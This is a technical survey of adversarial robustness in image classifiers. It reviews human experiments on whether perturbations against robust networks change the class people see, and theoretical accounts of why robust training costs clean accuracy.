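Most of the evidence that perturbations against robust networks are recognizable comes from researchers who knew which class the attack had targeted. A few experiments have tested people who did not know, and they confirm that attacks on robust networks can change what people see. This limits how much robustness is desirable, because once people see a dog in a picture that used to show a cat, a network that still classifies it as a cat is wrong.

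### Mistakes that people find reasonable

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) ran a pilot study with 11 people. They compared an ordinary network, a defensively distilled one and one trained with a penalty on the input gradient. Their targeted attacks turned digits into other digits, changing one or two pixels at a time on MNIST and taking repeated gradient-sign steps on SVHN.

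Each person saw 30 attacked images, ten for each network, without knowing the original digits. They typed the two most plausible answers for each image, or said that no digit was plausible. Ross and Doshi-Velez mention no time limit. They counted a network's mistake as reasonable if the person listed the target digit or found no digit plausible:

| Network | MNIST: target most plausible | SVHN: target most plausible | MNIST: mistake reasonable | SVHN: mistake reasonable |
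|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% | 23.5% | 25.4% |

The penalised network did best in every column, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are consistent with only 50 to 60 judgements per entry, and the differences from the ordinary network in reasonable mistakes had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The definition of "reasonable" is also generous, because an attack that made a digit unreadable would count.

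Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that adversarial training, unlike the gradient penalty, does not make networks more interpretable. But their human test did not include an adversarially trained network, and Tsipras and colleagues soon found clear human-aligned gradients in such networks.

### Faint effects on human choices

Perturbations against ordinary networks look like noise, but they can still influence people slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people on ImageNet photographs. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10.

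Elsayed and colleagues made their perturbations more likely to affect people in two ways. They attacked ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks tends to fool others too. They also blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of view.

Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and the person pressed a button for one of the two classes. People made more mistakes on attacked photographs than on photographs with the same perturbation added upside down. The upside-down version adds just as much noise but hardly affects networks, so a general loss of image quality cannot easily explain the difference.

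In another condition, the photograph belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" with a budget of 40 steps and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the targeted class more than half the time. The bias was significant among their faster responses but not among their slowest third.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that the attack raised error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. Their first experiment has the same number of participants in every condition as the 2018 study, so it probably uses the same data. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the attack and 8.9% with the control, but they acknowledge that such large perturbations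 may have hidden parts of the animals.

Their next three experiments avoided both brief viewing and large budgets. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The budgets ran from 2 to 16 brightness steps:

| Comparison | People | Bias above the 50% expected by chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards the true class or away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
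| Perturbed towards a wrong class, or the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class or another | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The third comparison is the most informative, because both versions carry a targeted perturbation and only the target differs. The bias grew with the perturbation budget in all three experiments, but it was only a few points in a forced choice, and participants could show it without seeing a cat in the picture. These results weaken the claim that people are completely insensitive to non-robust features, but they do not show that people can recognize ordinary perturbations.

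Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could predict a network's wrong label for many kinds of image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that much of this was educated guessing, based on superficial features such as colour and made easier by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for the choice of images, answers and attack, agreement fell to near chance. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' later experiments, because comparing two versions of one photograph removes many of these clues.

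### Perturbations from robust networks

Attacks on robust networks have a far larger effect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, recruited 119 people online, showed them photographs for 200 milliseconds each, and had them choose from nine classes, such as dog, frog and insect. At least two people judged each image in the analysis.

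Gaziv and colleagues made the perturbations with four ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They call an attack budget of up to 30 "low-norm", because people tolerate random noise of that size and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a budget of 30 on these images allows a typical change of about 20 brightness steps in every pixel value, so the perturbations are not subtle by the standards of CIFAR-10 benchmarks.

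An untargeted attack with a budget of 30 on the network trained at 3 stopped people from reporting the original class about 90% of the time. A targeted attack led them to report the chosen class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network and blending in a real photograph of the target class both had almost no effect.

The targeted attack also worked on photographs from other sources (51% and 55%) and on random noise (70%). The robust networks were still more fragile than people, who needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as much.

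This experiment is the closest human test of whether recognizability eventually declines as robustness increases. The network trained at 1 had a weaker effect on people than the one trained at 3. The network trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less than the one trained at 3 for a given attack budget, and it came a close second in a ranking of how small a targeted perturbation could be and still work. (Two of the scores behind this ranking lie outside the range of budgets that Gaziv and colleagues say they searched, so the order is more trustworthy than the numbers.)

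That pattern fits a peak at a moderate training strength, but three strengths are too few to locate one. The network trained at strength 10 still changed what people reported, so it was far from the collapse in Helland and VanHoudnos's experiment. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had a significantly weaker effect on people than those trained against ℓ2 attacks.

Brief viewing is less of a problem here than in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment. Gaziv and colleagues varied the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds and found little difference. However, 800 milliseconds is still brief, and a person who saw a dog with a frog's texture had to choose one of the nine answers.

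### Where attacks change the image

A network can need a large perturbation to fool it without the perturbation affecting anything people care about. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, measured the two properties separately in 283 networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

- **Strength:** the average ℓ2 size of the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer. They searched for it with three-step PGD, trying different budgets.
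- **Relevance to people:** the rank correlation between the perturbation and a map of the parts of the photograph that people find important. The maps come from ClickMe, a project in which participants marked these parts, such as animals' faces and cars' wheels.

As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them took larger perturbations (a correlation of 0.70), but the perturbations became less relevant to people (a correlation of −0.53). The most accurate network, at 89.6%, had a relevance score of −0.15, while one with 79.0% accuracy had a score of 0.38. Fooling most networks took either large perturbations that were irrelevant to people or small ones that were moderately relevant.

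This resembles the trade-off between robustness and recognizability that usually does not appear when only the strength of adversarial training varies, but it comes from comparing networks that differ in design, size and training data. The adversarially trained networks were a partial exception to the trade-off. Attacks on them were strong and moderately relevant, although the networks were inaccurate.

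Linsley and colleagues then trained 14 networks with the "neural harmonizer", a training term that makes a network's gradient map resemble the ClickMe map at several resolutions. Attacks on these networks were more relevant to people than attacks on any other network, and also had to be larger. For a ResNet-50, the average perturbation size was 14.7 with the harmonizer and 24.0 with adversarial training, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate.

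The measures have several weaknesses:

- Three steps of PGD make a weak attack, so some networks may be more fragile than they seem.
- The ℓ2 size of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, and the most accurate network takes larger images than most. The trend also held for ℓ∞ attacks, so image size cannot be the whole explanation.
- The harmonizer trains networks to match ClickMe maps, and the relevance score then tests them against ClickMe maps.
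- Nobody looked at the attacked images. The score records where a perturbation falls, so meaningless noise on a monkey's face would score well.

ClickMe maps are only one way to compare networks with people. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) combines neural, behavioural and engineering measures to examine whether more human-like networks are harder to attack.

### When resisting the change is the mistake

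A robustness benchmark relies on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the true class. The two-pixel example shows why one budget may not suit every direction. Suppose the true class depends only on the horizontal value, with A on the right and B on the left. Moving the A image at (1, 0) up by 1.5 leaves it in class A, while moving it left by 1.5 puts it at (−0.5, 0), in class B. A classifier that still predicts A after every change of length 1.5 gets the second image wrong. Training with a budget below 1 avoids this error but does not protect against longer vertical changes.

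Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the second kind of change, which alters the class people see but not the network's answer, an invariance adversarial example. Avoiding such errors completely would require a distance measure that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could use it to classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

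To make these examples from MNIST, their program took a test digit and searched for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then made the test digit more like that one, within a perturbation budget. They used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 of the brightness range, and an ℓ0 attack, which keeps the number of changed pixels small. They made 100 examples with each attack, and one of the researchers altered 50 more digits by hand.

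Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55% of digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The automatic ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21% of digits at a budget of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. Changes made by hand succeeded on 26% at a budget of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues then took the digits that people had relabelled and measured how often each network agreed with the new label:

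| Network | ℓ0 attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. The results for the smaller ℓ∞ budget come from few images, but a separate experiment showed the same pattern. When Tramèr and colleagues increased the adversarial training budget from 0 to 0.4, resistance to ordinary attacks rose and agreement with people on the altered digits fell. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

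Even a correct proof of robustness does not solve the problem, because it guarantees the original label even where people see another digit. One network was proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly, as originally labeled, under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically generated examples at that budget, including those that had not changed the digit people saw, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its label matched people's 12% of the time.

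This is direct evidence of excessive robustness, from answers to particular images, whereas Srinivas and colleagues inferred it from gradients and falling accuracy. Ordinary test accuracy may not reveal it because MNIST digits are neatly centred and seldom fall between two classes. On such images, a network can rely on robust features that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and still does after a perturbation of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training set improved agreement with people, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

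The result for handwritten digits does not carry over directly to photographs, where networks resist only much smaller perturbations. But in photographs too, the size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it changes what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25 brightness steps reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

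### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

The usual CIFAR-10 budget is even smaller, at 8 brightness steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether larger networks trained on more data could solve the task at that budget, and whether people could solve it.

They used TRADES with β = 5 and ten-step PGD to train networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights). The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on test images:

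L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. For synthetic data indistinguishable from real images, the fit gave A = 6.69, a = 0.24, B = 9.89, b = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Making the network ten times as large therefore reduces the first term by 42%. E does not shrink as the network and dataset grow, and it is higher when the synthetic images are worse.

According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate, and the previous best network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with less than a third as many parameters, and it reached 71.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, one point higher than the previous best. Their best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples, reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy.

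To find the ceiling, they fitted a straight line relating loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Setting L to 0.48 gives a robust accuracy of 89.8%, which is why they estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They calculate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI processors of the time.

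The ceiling is less certain than the scaling advice because it lies far beyond any network they trained. A second fitted formula gives E = 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87%. With synthetic images from one of their best real generators, the first formula's limit is about 84%. AutoAttack also gives results about a percentage point lower than this PGD attack. The fits describe one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different ceiling.

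### Attacked images that also fool people

AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research group classified all these attacked images and then the clean versions, working at their own pace over several days. They also rated their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, which can process images, classified the attacked images too.

On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, roughly 25 points lower than for the clean versions. GPT-4 correctly classified 44%. If people had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the ceiling from the scaling laws.

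Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and the rest showed no clear object. Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

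The raters had unlimited time, so brief viewing cannot explain these mistakes. But the sample is very small, and the raters knew the dataset and belonged to the team testing the idea. The assumption about the other 7,371 images also makes 90.5% an upper estimate of human accuracy on this set.

The perturbations account for only part of the gap between 90.5% and 100%. People also missed roughly 11% of the clean versions, or about 300 images, which accounts for three of the missing 9.5 points. Seeing each picture a second time may have helped them with the clean versions. People and the network agreed on a wrong class for only about 280 images, or 3% of the test set. So at a budget of 8/255, an attack on a very robust network sometimes changes the true class but usually doesn't.

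The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive but could be a coincidence. One is a scaling-law prediction of how often future networks will give the original label, and the other is human accuracy on attacks against one existing network. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that attacks on a more robust network could lower human accuracy further. A network can also score higher than people on a benchmark. The certified MNIST network gave the original label far more often than people did, and a CIFAR-10 network that did the same might be excessively robust.

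Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. Since AutoAttack makes new perturbations for each network, a list of invalid images for one network may be wrong for another. They also found that the weaker attacks used in training can produce invalid images. In one example, a perturbed image of a horse could be seen as either a dog or a horse, but it kept the label "horse" during training.

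Later work has not settled whether the ceiling is real. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 78.1% later in 2024, which would have been a clear advance on 73.7%, but a re-evaluation by Zhang and colleagues cast serious doubt on the claim. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still treated adversarial examples as an unsolved problem, and looked for the cause in the shape of networks' class regions rather than in invalid images.

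Another difficulty is that people may not agree on the true class. A more recent human study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), starts from the hypothesis that images on the boundary between two of a network's classes will also divide people. It reports that a limited amount of behavioural data was enough to match networks to the differences between individuals. Three raters are too few to distinguish an image that most people would misread from one that divides people evenly, so a benchmark that excluded invalid images would need a larger panel and a rule for disagreement.

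## Why robustness can cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unmodified images than ordinary networks do, and this loss of clean accuracy also limits how robust they can become. One possible cause is that no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the data. Other possible causes are that training fails to find such a classifier, or that the definition of robustness penalises correct answers.

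### A task on which no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which a very accurate classifier cannot be robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. For example, p could be 0.95, d could be 100 and η could be 0.3.

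The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has mean 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can move every weak feature by 0.6 towards the other class. Their average then has mean −0.3y, and the classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The attacker can also reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.4 but cannot change its sign, so a classifier that uses only that sign is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives every feature its ideal weight, has a clean accuracy of about 99.95%, but the attack on the weak features reduces this to about 0.6%.

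The theorem covers every possible classifier. If δ is the clean error (the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong) and the budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) · δ

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%. When clean accuracy is 95%, the limit is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

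The factor of 19 means that a classifier can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gives up. After the attack, 95% of inputs from class +1 have a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. So do the 5% of clean inputs from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that predicts +1 for this combination is therefore right on 95% of the attacked inputs from class +1 but wrong on 5% of the clean inputs from class −1, a ratio of 19 to 1.

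The result depends on two assumptions. The strong feature must sometimes be wrong, because otherwise a classifier could use it alone and make no mistakes. The budget must also be large enough to reverse the weak features. With a budget of 0.1, their average would still have the right sign 97.7% of the time, so the more accurate classifier would also be more robust.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while robust training gave them none. A classifier with ordinary training was robust when it could use only the strongly related pixels. Adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

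It is debatable whether the attacked inputs in their task should keep their original label. Someone who knew both distributions and saw a strong feature of +1 with weak features typical of class −1 would be almost certain the label was −1. Under the theorem, that answer is a mistake because the attacker started from class +1.

### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based TRADES on a simple division of the robust error, which is the share of images that an attacker can make the classifier get wrong:

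robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within the perturbation budget of its decision boundary. The table applies the division to their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255 and 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
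| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

The ordinary loss in TRADES puts images on the correct side of the decision boundary, while the penalty pushes the boundary away from them. Where images of two classes lie close together, the boundary cannot be far from both groups without putting one of them on the wrong side. A larger β gives the penalty more weight, which reduces boundary error but increases clean error.

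As β grows, further increases remove less boundary error for each point of clean error they add. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 removed 22 points of boundary error and added 4 points of clean error. Raising it from 1 to 5 removed 11 points and added 5. Robust accuracy falls once an increase in β adds more clean error than it removes in boundary error. At the extreme of β = 10,000, Helland and VanHoudnos's network had no boundary error and a clean error of 90%.

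A classifier's error rate is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that a smooth loss and a smooth penalty together limit how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error. They extend the method to more classes but don't prove the same limit there.

They also give an example in which the conflict is unavoidable. The inputs are points on a line divided into intervals of length ε, which alternate between two classes. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no clean error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

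Both parts of the error can be zero if the classes are far enough apart that a boundary between them can stay more than ε from every image, so dividing the error this way does not by itself imply a trade-off.

### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They call data r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. These are the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found, converted to brightness steps out of 255:

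| Dataset | Usual budget | Two training images of different classes | A test image and a training image of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

Except for a few duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and the reduced ImageNet, any two images from different classes are more than twice the usual perturbation budget apart, so an attacker cannot turn them into the same image.

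They then prove that if the classes are separated, a classifier can have perfect clean and robust accuracy. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still picks the correct class. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 brightness steps, more than three times the usual limit on perturbations.

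Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. But their classifier needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, including images nobody has collected. With only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. A new photograph of a cat may be far from every training image of a dog but even farther from every training image of a cat, in which case the classifier would label it a dog.

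Separation is also weak evidence that the labels are learnable. If all the images in a collection are far apart, they are separated under any labelling, even a random one. A classifier that stores each image with its label would be accurate and robust on that collection, but could not predict random labels for new images.

The task of Tsipras and colleagues shows the same problem. Yang and colleagues reply that its classes are not separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions overlap. This is true of the full distribution, but the classes in a typical dataset drawn from it would be separated. Among 50,000 examples with the numbers used above, the closest two from different classes would be about 2 apart, more than three times the perturbation budget of 0.6. The dataset would look about as well separated as SVHN, although no classifier can be both very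 accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements of particular datasets do not guarantee a perfect classifier for the whole distribution.

Separation also doesn't guarantee that the original label remains correct after a perturbation. The MNIST images would still be separated at a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, but Tramèr and colleagues changed the digit people saw while staying within that budget.

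In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93.5% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% of the corresponding test images. The network was therefore highly accurate and robust on the images it was trained on, but much of this did not carry over to new ones. The ordinary network's clean accuracy fell by only 6 percentage points between training and test images, compared with 16 for the robust network.

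Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed these gaps. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. With adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy slightly.

More smoothness did not always improve accuracy. On the reduced ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 halved the estimated local Lipschitz constant, but clean accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.9% and robust accuracy stayed at about 82%.

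### Too few training images

A robust classifier may need far more training examples than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for inputs with d features, normally distributed around a different centre for each class. When the noise in each feature grows as d^¼, a single training example can give 99% clean accuracy. But robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of ε requires about ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the learning method.

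A linear classifier shows where the extra examples are needed. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the centre of each class is +1 or −1 in every feature, with opposite signs for the two classes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights.

With one training example, the weights are very noisy, but most of the noise cancels when the classifier adds up the 10,000 products for a new input. The score for the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so clean accuracy is nearly 100%. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5 times the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The noise does not cancel in this norm, because the norm adds up absolute values. The norm is about 25,000, so the attack lowers the score by about 12,600 and nearly always succeeds.

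With ten examples, averaging reduces the noise in each weight to about 0.95. The norm falls to about 11,400 and the attack lowers the score by only 5,700, so it almost always fails. The nine extra examples make hardly any difference to clean accuracy but are essential for robust accuracy.

The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analyse inputs whose features are all −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each feature to the nearer value before classification removes any perturbation smaller than 1. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a similar rounding step gave almost the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1. Photographs have many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy information.

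The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) shows that several later proofs of this gap also concern normal distributions. These proofs therefore do not determine the gap's size for photographs. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which mainly studies 1-Lipschitz networks, also identifies learning robust classifiers that work on new images as the difficulty, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

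These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why robust training lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies this question using linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. In its examples, the added training points can increase the error on ordinary inputs even though they are all correctly labeled and the true model is both accurate and robust.

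Suppose the true model is a weighted sum of three inputs, and its first two weights are 1 and 0. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third weight but not the first two. Many models fit this point, and the learner chooses the one with the smallest weights, which sets the first two to 0. If the first two inputs have variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error on new data is 1 × 1² = 1, whatever the variance of the third.

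Adding the correctly labelled point (1, 1, 0) requires the first two weights to add up to 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. Since the second input varies much more, the error rises to (1 + 10) × 0.5² = 2.75. Fitting local perturbations can likewise increase a larger model's error on ordinary inputs, by improving the model in directions that matter little for those inputs and making it worse in directions that matter more.

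This drop in accuracy disappears when the training data cover every direction. Raghunathan and colleagues show that unlabelled data can also remove it. Their method, robust self-training, first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label extra inputs, then trains a robust model on all the data. In the example, the method keeps the sum of the first two weights at 1 while bringing predictions on typical inputs close to the ordinary model's. This gives weights of 10/11 and 1/11 and an error of about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, the method never increases the clean error in linear regression without label noise.

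### Networks too small for a smooth fit

A network may also have too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters trained on n examples in d dimensions. Apart from logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on the noise in the labels, they prove that a model that fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

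√(nd/p)

Fitting n examples with d dimensions each takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d takes roughly nd. With only n parameters and 1,000-dimensional inputs, the constant would therefore rise to around √1,000, or about 32.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any slowly changing function take nearly the same value at almost every input. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore matches n random labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

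The minimum number of parameters a model needs to fit the data smoothly is close to nd, where n is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of each. A model can do this by placing a small bump of the right height around each example, which takes d numbers for the bump's position and one for its height.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks but call the comparison highly speculative. They replace d with a smaller effective dimension because images vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. For the 60,000 training images in MNIST, with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law implies that a robust network needs about 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters.

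For ImageNet, they assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. The law then requires 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. However, they also cite an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40. With 14 million images, the law would then require about 560 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. The law therefore gives no firm estimate of how large a robust ImageNet network must be.

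Other distributions may need fewer parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) concludes that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit in general. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that this line of research also produced a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant that grows as n^(1/d). For 60,000 images (n) with 784 pixels each (d), n^(1/d) is only about 1.01, so this limit constrains almost nothing. The same paper reports an extension of the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

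The law limits how well a network can fit its training data, but it does not directly limit accuracy on new images. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was large enough to classify most attacked training images correctly, so its size cannot explain most of its failures on test images. Size is a more plausible limit for ImageNet, or for CIFAR-10 networks trained on very large numbers of synthetic images. Under the law, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of images to keep the Lipschitz constant the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling fit also implies that the two should grow at roughly the same rate, although it is based on test loss rather than fit to the training data.

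### An objective that asks for too much smoothness

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the trade-off to the objective of adversarial training. Let q(x) be the true class probabilities for an image x and f(x) the classifier's probabilities. The usual objective is equivalent to minimising

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(q(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

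Robustness requires the classifier to give the perturbed image the probabilities that are correct for the original. If the true probabilities change within the perturbation budget, this requirement penalises a classifier that reproduces them exactly.

For example, suppose two equally common images lie within the perturbation budget of each other. The true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. A classifier that outputs these exact probabilities has an average robust loss of about 0.27. A classifier that outputs 0.75 for both has a loss of 0.06, although it is wrong about both probabilities. The objective therefore favours the smoother, less accurate classifier.

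Pang and colleagues propose comparing the classifier with the true probabilities at the perturbed image:

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(q(x + δ) ‖ f(x + δ)) ]

They call this the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. A classifier that gives the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so accuracy and robustness now have the same ideal solution.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a perturbed photograph, so they cannot minimise SCORE directly. If a true distance measure D replaces the KL divergence, however, SCORE and the usual robust loss R are related by

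|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, as measured by D. When R is large, reducing it also lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once R falls below C, reducing it further raises the lower limit, because the classifier has become smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional test, SCORE began to rise when R reached about 0.12, the value of C in that test.

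In practice, Pang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with squared error, which has a similar bound. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 83.5% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.4%. The gain is weak evidence for their explanation, because the new loss still penalizes changes in the output under perturbation. Squared error also gives less weight than KL to images the network gets badly wrong, which might alone explain the improvement.

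Pang and colleagues' argument applies to probabilities more than to final answers. In the cat example, "cat" is the most likely class for both images, so a classifier with the true probabilities would make no mistake in a standard robustness test. They assume that the most likely class never changes within the budget, so the usual definition of robust accuracy needs no correction under their assumption. If people see a different class after the perturbation, that definition is wrong too. Pang and colleagues also accept that limited training data can cause a trade-off even with SCORE.

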